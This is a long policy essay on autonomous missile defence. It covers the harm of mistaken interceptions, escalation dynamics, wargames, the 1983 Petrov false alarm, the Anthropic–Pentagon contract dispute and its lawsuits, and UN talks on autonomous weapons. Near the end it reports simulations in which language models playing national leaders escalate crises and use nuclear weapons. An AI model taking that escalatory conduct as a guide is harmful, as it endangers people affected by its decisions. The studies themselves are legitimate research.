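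The number of held tracks would need to match what the crew can handle. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured how accurately people classified 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, then used the results to design rules for referring decisions to them. The researchers discarded data from 10 of the 28 participants, who had completed less than 55 per cent of their tasks, so the results may overstate how well people do this work. The experiment is more useful as a method for setting a crew's workload than as evidence for a particular limit.

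Displaying a system's uncertainty might give an operator a reason to doubt its advice. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when the source was described as still in testing. The comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the source described as extensively tested was no more accurate in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no bearing on accuracy. A missile defence system that displayed a misleading confidence figure could influence its crew in the same way.

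Showing operators the evidence may be safer than recommending an action. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice. Accurate advice helped the pilots, but those who received wrong advice did worse than those who had none. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended displays that present information without recommending an action, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The Tomahawk designers similarly had the computer find every missile that could reach a target and left the choice to a person. For an air-defence crew, this might mean displaying "no transponder reply, second radar unavailable" instead of "hostile". The longer message would take more time to read, so this approach suits a few doubtful tracks better than a large raid.

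A system could also return to a less autonomous mode automatically when something goes wrong. JAPCC gives the example of an uncrewed boat whose propeller is fouled by seaweed. The automation raises the engine's power to maintain speed, which can hide the problem until the system suddenly fails. JAPCC proposes a design in which the machine warns its operator and gradually reduces its own autonomy.

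Air France Flight 447 shows the danger of handing control back at a bad moment. Over the Atlantic in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft amid confusing alerts, and it crashed. A missile defence system that handed control back halfway through a raid would likewise leave its crew with the most difficult tracks and the least preparation. Handing control back before the attack would be much safer. On the Gettysburg, a clear warning hours earlier about the faulty friend-or-foe equipment could have led the crew to rely on it less.

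Drills could make all of these designs work better, provided they include the machine's mistakes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note criticism that Patriot training emphasised rote drills over judgment, and JAPCC recommends regular practice with simulated critical events. Drills with a realistic error rate would rarely show a crew a mistake. If software makes one mistake in 1,000 engagements, a crew that practises 50 has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing none. Trainers would have to add mistakes deliberately, but too many could teach the crew to distrust a good system. Counting both the wrong shots and the justified shots that each crew stops would help trainers find the balance.

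## What a mistaken interception could cause, on the ground and in space

The software and its supervisor will fail to stop some mistaken shots, so the case for automatic fire also depends on how much harm those shots would do. Emil Michael thought the harm would be small because the interception would happen in space. He is probably right about many shots, but a few could be disastrous, depending on what the interceptor hits and how the country underneath responds.

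### Why a shot in space can seem safe

There are usually no bystanders near the target. A missile late in its boost phase is far above any aircraft, and a warhead coasting through space is hundreds of kilometres from almost everyone. Failing to fire could be catastrophic, because one nuclear warhead can kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city. An interceptor fired at nothing might cost $30 million and would mostly burn up as it falls. On that comparison, a defence should accept many wasted shots.

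The comparison suits ballistic missiles better than the hypersonic missile in Michael's example, because a hypersonic glider spends most of its flight inside the atmosphere. The glider flies well above airliners, but an interceptor launched from land or sea has to climb through their airspace, and wreckage falls on whatever is below. Only a shot at the glider's booster, or at the glider before it re-enters the atmosphere, could happen in space.

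### Space launches that look like attacks

Space rockets look much like long-range missiles while their motors burn, and sometimes the two are nearly the same machine. Stein and colleagues point out that Russia's Dnepr space launcher uses the first two stages of the SS-18 nuclear missile and lifts off from the same silos. The launch site is a useful but inconclusive clue, since China launches its astronauts from Jiuquan, in the same region as one of its missile silo fields.

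The rocket's path is better evidence, but it takes time to measure. Stein and colleagues calculated how many orbital interceptors a defence would need if it fired 45, 30 or 15 seconds after a launch. Firing after 15 seconds requires the fewest interceptors but leaves practically no time for a decision, and they warn that such a system might attack peaceful space launches or sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments on short flights. It would also need sensors that detect launches at least twice as fast as the American Physical Society panel expects. Stein and colleagues infer that the Congressional Budget Office nevertheless assumed a delay of about 15 seconds when it estimated the cost of a national missile defence in May 2026.

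Governments could reduce the risk of a mistaken interception by announcing space launches in advance and programming the software not to fire on them. An enemy might disguise an attack as an announced launch, but a launch pad can send up only one rocket at a time, so this would be a poor way to start a large war. This exemption would be a more serious weakness against a country that planned to fire a single missile.

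A mistaken shot could cause a crisis even if it hit nothing. To stop North Korean missiles during their boost phase, the United States would often have to intercept them hundreds of kilometres inside China. The American Physical Society panel expects the United States to fire several interceptors, perhaps dozens, in each response. Their last stages, and any interceptors that missed, would come down in China or Russia. The panel therefore says that firing by mistake "could be very serious". Chinese officers would see American weapons descending on their country when there was no missile to intercept.

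### Debris and damaged warheads

A boosting missile has not reached the speed needed to stay in orbit, so most of its pieces would fall back within about half an hour. The danger to other spacecraft is greater if the interceptor hits a satellite, or a space launcher that has nearly reached orbit. When the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites in 2008, it chose a low altitude so that the debris would soon re-enter the atmosphere. Even a shot planned with this care can endanger satellites well above it. The Missile Defense Agency told The Space Review that most fragments stayed near the altitude of the intercept but a handful went much higher.

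Hitting a real missile can also harm bystanders. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, explain in *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) that the warhead may survive a boost-phase interception, depending on where the interceptor strikes. Because the missile has lost its thrust, the warhead then falls short of its target. If the missile was fired from North Korea at the United States, the warhead could land in China, Russia, Canada or a part of the United States closer to the launch site, and it could still explode.

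The American Physical Society panel doubts that anyone can time an interception to prevent this. It adds that the explosion would happen during a nuclear war and probably in a thinly populated area, so the defence might still have saved many lives. That is a reasonable argument for firing, though the people living there would have had no say. The later the interception, the closer to the United States the warhead falls, so extra seconds for a human decision can change which country it lands in.

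The warhead might instead explode when the interceptor hits it, by accident or by design. The flash could blind the defence's sensors while other missiles are still rising. If the booster breaks up but the warhead survives, the debris can hide the warhead from the next layer of defence.

### Interceptors that can destroy satellites

A weapon that can hit a missile in space can often hit a satellite too. The Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, says both American systems for intercepting missiles in midcourse can do this. One of them, the ship-based SM-3, hit a satellite in 2008. Orbital interceptors would be more capable, and the American Physical Society panel expects that they could reach every satellite, including those in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where countries keep some of their missile-warning satellites.

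An interceptor that hit a Russian or Chinese warning satellite by mistake would kill nobody directly, but it could look like preparation for a nuclear attack, because a country might blind its enemy's warning system just before launching one. The country that lost the satellite would then have less information for judging whether more was coming.

An innocent interception is harder to interpret if the interceptor can also hit satellites. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that in September 2026 the secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, acknowledged that the United States had "space control weapons" in orbit. A rival that saw an interceptor leave its platform would have to work out whether it was heading for a missile or a satellite. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* adds that if software chose the target, even the Americans might find it hard to reconstruct why. It proposes that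 such systems record what they detected, the options they evaluated and the software version they were running. After a mistaken interception, a government could use those records to explain what happened, although a frightened rival might not believe them.

### When a defence should fire

An earlier formula for deciding when to fire assumed that interceptors always hit, but a more realistic one allows for misses. In it, *p* is the probability that an object is an attacking missile, *q* is the chance that firing would stop the missile, *M* is the harm the missile would do if not stopped, and *F* is the harm of a mistaken shot.

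If the defence holds fire, the expected harm is *pM*. If it fires, the expected harm is *p*(1 − *q*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Firing is therefore better when *pqM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *qM*).

Suppose *q* is 0.5, close to the record of America's ground-based defence against long-range missiles. That system hit its target in 11 of 20 scripted tests, according to the American Physical Society panel. If a missed missile does 1,000 units of harm and a mistaken shot does 10, the defence should fire when the chance of a real attack exceeds 10/510, or about 2 per cent. If a mistaken shot is as harmful as a missed missile, the threshold is 1,000/1,500, or about 67 per cent.

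The table applies both thresholds to the alarm probabilities in the earlier example of a barrage and an ordinary day.

| Alarm | Chance it is right | Mistake does little harm (2% threshold) | Mistake is as bad as a missed missile (67% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage, one sensor | 92% | Fire | Fire |
| Peacetime, one sensor | 0.1% | Hold | Hold |
| Peacetime, two independent sensors | 9% | Fire | Hold |
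| Peacetime, three independent sensors | 91% | Fire | Fire |

The harm a mistaken shot would do does not affect the decision to fire during the barrage, or in peacetime when only one sensor raises the alarm. It does affect the decision in the third row, where the evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. Firing on the single-sensor peacetime alarm would be justified only if a mistaken shot did less than about 0.5 units of harm, or one two-thousandth of the harm of a missed missile.

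Most of *F* may come from the war a mistake could start. If a mistaken shot had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war 100 times as harmful as one missile, that risk would add 1,000 units to *F* and raise the threshold from 2 to 67 per cent. Supporters of automatic fire can answer that a missile that gets through might start the same war. If it always did, *M* would rise to 101,000 and the threshold would fall back to about 2 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much more likely war is after a missile lands than after a mistaken shot, and nobody has good data on either probability.

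A second layer of defence is a reason to wait for better evidence. If a later interceptor has an even chance of stopping the missile, the expected harm from holding fire now is halved, and the thresholds for firing rise to about 4 and 80 per cent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models a similar choice for an intelligence analyst, who can warn a leader now or wait to learn more at the risk of leaving too little time to respond.

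The boost phase leaves no time to estimate the harm a mistaken interception could cause. The National Academies concluded that a commander would need authority in advance to fire as soon as sensors detected a threatening missile. Officials would therefore have to make that estimate in peacetime, for launches they had not yet seen. They could at least set different thresholds for firing in different places, with a low one over the empty Pacific and a much higher one over China.

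### How one mistake could lead to others

A mistaken shot can lead to a larger conflict in two ways, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls accidental and inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a country does something it never meant to do, such as shooting down a rocket with astronauts aboard. In inadvertent escalation, it acts deliberately but crosses a line it did not know about. Destroying a correctly identified North Korean missile over China could cause inadvertent escalation if Beijing mistook the interceptors for an attack. Better target recognition would make accidental escalation less likely but would do little to prevent inadvertent escalation.

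Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, and say military accidents have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. But in most of those cases, people had time to ask what had happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares fights between autonomous weapons to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similar worry about "flash wars". CNAS (2021) adds that wars might be harder to end if combat became too fast for people to follow.

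The comparison with share trading applies only to some weapons. Trading programs react to one another's trades, whereas a missile defence is meant to react only to missiles. Phalanx guns on two ships cannot set each other off, because neither fires at anything that the other would classify as an attack on its ship. A chain reaction can start only if one side's machines classify the other side's defensive action as an attack. Orbital interceptors could meet that condition. An American interceptor fired at a false alarm might pass close to a Chinese satellite, and the satellite's automatic protection might blind a nearby American sensor with a laser. Golden Dome's software might then classify the loss of the sensor as a sign of attack and switch to a more automatic setting.

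If each action provokes *r* further actions on average, and *r* is less than 1, one mistake leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) actions in total, counting the mistake itself. The total is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the average total keeps growing unless something outside the process stops it. Stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall in prices, and a missile defence could similarly stop firing after a set number of shots unless a person renewed its authority. However, an enemy could use up those shots with cheap rockets before launching the real attack.

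Each country might also reduce the risk on its own by deciding what its machines must never do. Breaking Defense reported that experts in a tabletop game on drones and uncrewed ships, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, concluded that the United States should adopt new safety rules even if China refused to. A similar rule for interceptors might forbid automatic fire at anything already in orbit. This would do little to weaken missile defence, because missiles in their boost phase are not in orbit.

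### What an enemy could learn by testing the defence

General Guetlein plans to automate more as the threat accelerates, and an enemy could test what triggers the change. It could launch a few rockets or move some missile units, then watch for changes in American radar signals, satellite movements and radio traffic. After enough trials, it might know roughly what raises the level of automation. It could then keep a real attack below that threshold, so that people still had to approve each shot. It could also trigger more automation when a mistake would embarrass the United States, such as shortly before another country's space launch.

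An enemy could also trick the defence into using up its interceptors. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching sounding rockets whose heat resembles that of a DF-31 nuclear missile. They expect a system that fires sooner and more automatically to be easier to fool this way. The American Physical Society panel estimates that after a false alarm, other interceptors would take about 200 seconds to move into place, so a real missile launched a minute after a fake one might meet no defence.

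The defence could keep its triggers secret, change them often and require several kinds of sensor to agree. Gopalaswamy and Dant's example of debris that resembles a launch shows why relying on one kind of sensor would be unwise. But if China does not know what the triggers are, it may set one off by accident and make the system more automatic.

### What wargames have found

RAND, an American research organisation, tested some of these ideas in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to hold it back. All the countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the project, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

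Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, describes the main moves. During a naval exercise, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China simply watched. A Chinese AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China began submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a large missile attack on the allied fleet.

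RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. The American players could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed craft carried little risk. That second mistake is relevant to space, where nearly every target is uncrewed. A government might shoot at a satellite because nobody would die, without realising that its rival was willing to kill people in response.

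The autonomous missile defences did not start the fighting in this game. Fukuda considers such defences less likely to cause escalation than offensive weapons, especially if a person can step in, though he notes that they could hit a civilian aircraft. RAND also found that players changed their weapons' level of autonomy to show resolve. An enemy could therefore interpret a move up Guetlein's scale as a show of resolve, even if commanders intended it only as a precaution.

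RAND called its study exploratory and recommended more games. Different players might have acted differently, and one game cannot show how often machines would cause escalation. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that games played only once or twice are valuable mainly for showing how and why people reach their decisions. By that standard, the confusion over the blockade is more informative than the missile attack that ended the game.

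Newer simulations use AI models as players, so they are easier to repeat. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models act as the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides chose at the same time from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. Its opponent had to respond without knowing whether the escalation was deliberate, as would a country on the receiving end of a mistaken interception. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

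League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, obtained a different result from Payne, whom they cite as finding that 95 per cent of the simulations involved tactical nuclear weapons. In their own game, about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, the AI players repeatedly found ways to avoid war. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson's game differed from Payne's in more than one way. For example, players described their own moves instead of choosing from a list. Because League and Dawson ran only a few games, they cannot say which difference mattered.

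Both simulations are about AI that advises or replaces national leaders, whereas software that aims an interceptor would not weigh threats or national goals. The results are therefore more relevant to what happens after a mistaken shot, if a government asks an AI model how to respond.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites detected what appeared to be missiles rising from the United States. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the system showed five missiles and rated confidence in the warning as "highest". Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The warning was triggered by sunlight reflected from clouds, which the system had misidentified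 as the heat of rocket motors.

The Petrov case is mainly about retaliation, though people often cite it as a reason to keep humans in control of weapons generally. His report could have influenced a decision to launch Soviet nuclear missiles. Launching them would not have stopped the five that seemed to be incoming, and a country whose weapons can survive an attack can wait to see whether it is real. Retaliating early therefore gains relatively little, while retaliating against a false alarm could kill millions. If a mistake did 100,000 units of harm and acting at once prevented 500, the formula would require 99.5 per cent certainty. An interceptor, by contrast, has to be launched before the missile arrives, and one launched in response to sunlit clouds would have had no missile to hit.

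An independent sensor that detects the heat of launches is a sensible trigger for automatic fire, but that kind of sensor failed in the 1983 Petrov incident. If the Soviet Union had owned orbital interceptors triggered by that sensor, it would have fired them at points above American missile fields, and the United States might reasonably have taken this for the start of a war.

Petrov's reasoning about numbers would also be less useful today. According to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), Guetlein said in September that Golden Dome's priorities were attacks by "rogue" nations and "decapitation" attacks, meaning surprise strikes on a country's leaders. Either could involve only a few missiles, so an operator could not dismiss a report of five as too small to be a real attack.

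### Whether missile defence reduces the pressure to retaliate

With a working defence, leaders can intercept a reported missile instead of waiting for it to hit or striking back, and find out afterwards whether the launch was an accident. This is an old argument for missile defence. CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense* lists GPALS, a planned American system meant to stop between 10 and 200 warheads, including any launched by accident by a major nuclear power. Horowitz and colleagues similarly think that well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a crisis.

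Leaders will feel less pressure only if they trust the defence. A system that stops each missile half the time has about a 3 per cent chance of stopping all five missiles in an attack, assuming the shots are independent. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need to stop each missile about 99 per cent of the time. But the less reliable system could still help with a single accidental launch, because it would have an even chance of saving a city.

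Critics reply that rivals will build weapons to get past the defence. The American Physical Society panel thinks the prospect of hundreds more American interceptors gives China an incentive to expand its arsenal. Stein and colleagues count 320 silos in three new Chinese missile fields. It is hard to say how many are a response to missile defence, because China also has reason to protect its missiles from an American first strike. The Atlantic Council, by contrast, argues that the United States needs a broader defence because missiles are growing in number and variety.

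Some likely countermeasures would make human control harder. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a missile could finish its boost phase in 100 seconds if it were only 5 per cent heavier. An interceptor released after 45 seconds would have 55 seconds to reach the missile. If a person spent 30 of those seconds deciding, covering the same area would take nearly five times as many interceptors.

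Stein and colleagues think attacks on the interceptors themselves would threaten stability much more than faster missiles or larger arsenals would. Russia has deployed lasers that can dazzle satellites, and American officials say it is developing a nuclear weapon for low orbit. A nuclear explosion there could disable satellites belonging to many countries. North Korea announced in February 2026 that it too wanted weapons to attack satellites.

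Rivals might also automate their own nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries to accept riskier forms of automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. If Golden Dome looked effective enough to cause that fear in Russia or China, either government might give machines a larger part in deciding whether to launch. A false alarm like the one in 1983 would be most dangerous if machines had that role.

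## Whether permission for missile defence stays limited to missile defence

The case for automatic interception depends on features specific to missile defence. The target has nobody aboard, the deadline is short, and failing to fire can lead to many deaths. The case is much weaker for a drone that hunts soldiers, even if similar software runs both weapons. Critics fear that an exemption for missile defence will gradually extend to other weapons. Pentagon officials object to relying on exemptions at all, because they think nobody can list in advance every case that will need one. The two views came into conflict in the winter of 2025–26, when the Pentagon and Anthropic tried to renegotiate a contract.

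### The negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already a trusted supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and that the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

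Emil Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and disliked the contracts he inherited. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's contract listed 25 pages of things he could not do, including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

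Michael challenged the first ban with his two scenarios, the hypersonic missile and the drone swarm over a base where people are asleep. According to his account in SecurityWeek, Anthropic offered an exception for each. He replied that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what Anthropic was offering. Michael told Pirate Wires that the company's answer on missiles was "just call me" whenever the Pentagon needed an exception. He said in a sworn declaration that this came from a meeting on 4 December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for authorisation. Anthropic called his account "patently false", and Michael answered that 20 people in the room could confirm it. A company spokesman has since said that every version of the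 contract wording Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defence. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, found no evidence in the record that the company had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Michael would have been right to refuse to telephone a company during a 90-second engagement. But a clause agreed in peacetime that permitted missile interception would not delay the response.

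Anthropic says the dispute is about what its product could safely do. In emails to Michael, Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He wrote in January that the company based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

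A separate dispute made matters worse. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive asked the contractor Palantir how the military had used Claude in the operation. Michael said the executive had implied that Anthropic might withdraw the software or restrict it during an operation. Anthropic denies this and says it has discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. According to the court's order, neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to Claude's use in the Maduro operation.

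### Whether exceptions can work

Michael's objection is a good one if each exception covers a single scenario. A contract that allowed Claude to help only against a drone swarm would need amending before Claude could help against a cruise missile. But an exception can cover a whole category, as the exemptions in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons do. The directive's drafters did not have to foresee every battle, although they widened the list of exemptions after eleven years.

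The stronger part of his objection is about who decides on a new case. Pentagon officials decide under the directive, whereas Anthropic's terms would have required the military to negotiate with a private company that could refuse. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. A government can reasonably want to avoid that dependence and still accept that autonomous weapons need limits.

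A clause allowing all lawful uses removes the supplier's restrictions but leaves the Pentagon's directive and the law of war in place, so it does not authorise every autonomous weapon. However, the Pentagon can rewrite the directive by itself, and a revision is already overdue. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the June memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has authority to set the limit.

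Anthropic's restrictions would have been a weak barrier in any case. According to the court's order, they were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically, read the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the military used its models. If the Pentagon had accepted an exception for missile defence and then used Claude to direct drones against infantry, Anthropic might never have found out.

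### The designation and the lawsuits

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger in the first threat and as essential to national security in the second.

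Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the message "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

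| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reasons | The government punished the company for its criticism, gave it no hearing first and misapplied the law | The company might alter Claude in ways that deny the military functions it needs, and its motive is irrelevant |

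Lin thought the government's evidence of danger was thin. It consisted mainly of a four-page memorandum by Michael warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. She found it undisputed that the company cannot alter a model or shut it down once the military has deployed it. She also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the much broader penalties.

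The appeals court in Washington was more concerned with future versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new model through training and that the military cannot keep using old ones forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The two courts' factual findings are compatible, since a company can be unable to change a deployed model and still build refusals into the next one.

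The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over a detailed inquiry into each contractor's uses of Claude. That preference resembles Michael's complaint about exceptions, but the judges were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a product, not whether rules for autonomous weapons can distinguish missile defence from other uses. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a supplier's openly stated restrictions, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

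Neither case has ended. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary order reached another appeals court in April, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). In Washington, the company asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

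Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon, for now, keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. Michael says Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted his terms. Under the June memorandum, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their AI.

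The dispute gives critics one kind of evidence that permission for missile defence spreads to other uses. Michael used two defensive scenarios, which almost nobody opposes, to argue for a clause covering every lawful use. But the dispute does not show that the Pentagon gave any weapon more autonomy to fire, because its rules on autonomous weapons stayed the same.

### Evidence that autonomy is spreading

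In 2023 the Pentagon extended its missile-defence exemption to cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles, which is the clearest case of such a permission being widened. The extension was public and still required a supervisor, so it was modest, but it moved the exemption away from its original purpose of protecting people.

A permission can also spread to new situations without any change to the rule. The Army used Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, and by 2003 crews were using it in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, a setting it was poorly suited to.

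Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026, released in October, covers bases, critical infrastructure and other sites inside the United States. According to Vincent, Hegseth tells officials to speed up safety reviews and radio frequency allocation. He also calls for a single approval process that would clear tested equipment for military networks in days or weeks instead of months. Under the corrected version of 5 November, completed legal reviews go through the counter-drone task force's own legal adviser. Vincent reports that this version also drops a sentence about a particular government lawyer helping to coordinate reviews before fielding.

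The orders speed up purchasing and deployment, but none of the reported provisions changes who must approve a shot, so they do not appear to loosen human control. They could still make mistakes more likely, because a hurried safety review may miss a fault like the one in the Gettysburg's friend-or-foe equipment. Hegseth also wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. In context he seems to mean paperwork, but a commander could read the phrase more broadly, and many of the sites being protected are close to civilian air traffic.

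On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to choose the commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operating by 1 October. Officials are to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass a law in time, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memorandum.

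The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons. Despite its name, the command is a change in organisation and purchasing, and the reported plan contains no rule on human control. An uncrewed weapon may have a remote pilot who makes every decision. But the command will want its weapons to keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and letting them choose their own targets is one way to do that. Its commander may therefore become an influential advocate for looser rules, including for weapons that attack people.

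These developments support part of the critics' fear. The Pentagon is buying more weapons that could act autonomously, and it has removed at least one supplier that wanted to restrict them. It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon has also given machines more freedom to fire, because the revised directive and the operating modes that commanders choose are not public.

### Limits that Congress could write

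Congress could stop the Pentagon from widening an exemption unilaterally. It would usually do so through the annual defence bill, and the Arms Control Association has reported that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the fiscal 2027 bill.

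Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised directive into defence legislation once the Pentagon issues it. This would make the limits harder to change, but lawmakers would be giving legal force to rules they have not yet seen. Horowitz also wants Congress to stay involved, and notes growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the limits Congress sets. A law would therefore need a means of enforcement, such as regular reports to the committees that control the military's budget.

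Any exception for missile defence would need careful wording. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt time-critical defences from its proposed five-second minimum for human decisions. A short deadline alone is a poor test, because a drone that meets an enemy patrol at close range may also have only seconds to act. An exception would be harder to extend to other uses if it required both a short deadline and a target with nobody aboard, such as a missile or a drone in flight. Some militaries would resist excluding crewed aircraft, but those are the targets for which a mistake is most likely to kill someone.

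A good exception would also expire unless Congress renewed it every few years. To get it renewed, the Pentagon would have to show how often crews had used automatic fire, what they had used it against, and what mistakes had occurred. Lawmakers could add new kinds of threat at each renewal, which would make Michael's worry about the next 20 years less serious.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules would be legally binding.

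About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on them. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and any one of them could have blocked it because the convention works by consensus. The chair had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

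China has taken a middle position that would require it to give up little. In a 2022 working paper it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human involvement throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the ban would cover hardly any interceptors, because a commander can usually switch them off and they target missiles, not people.

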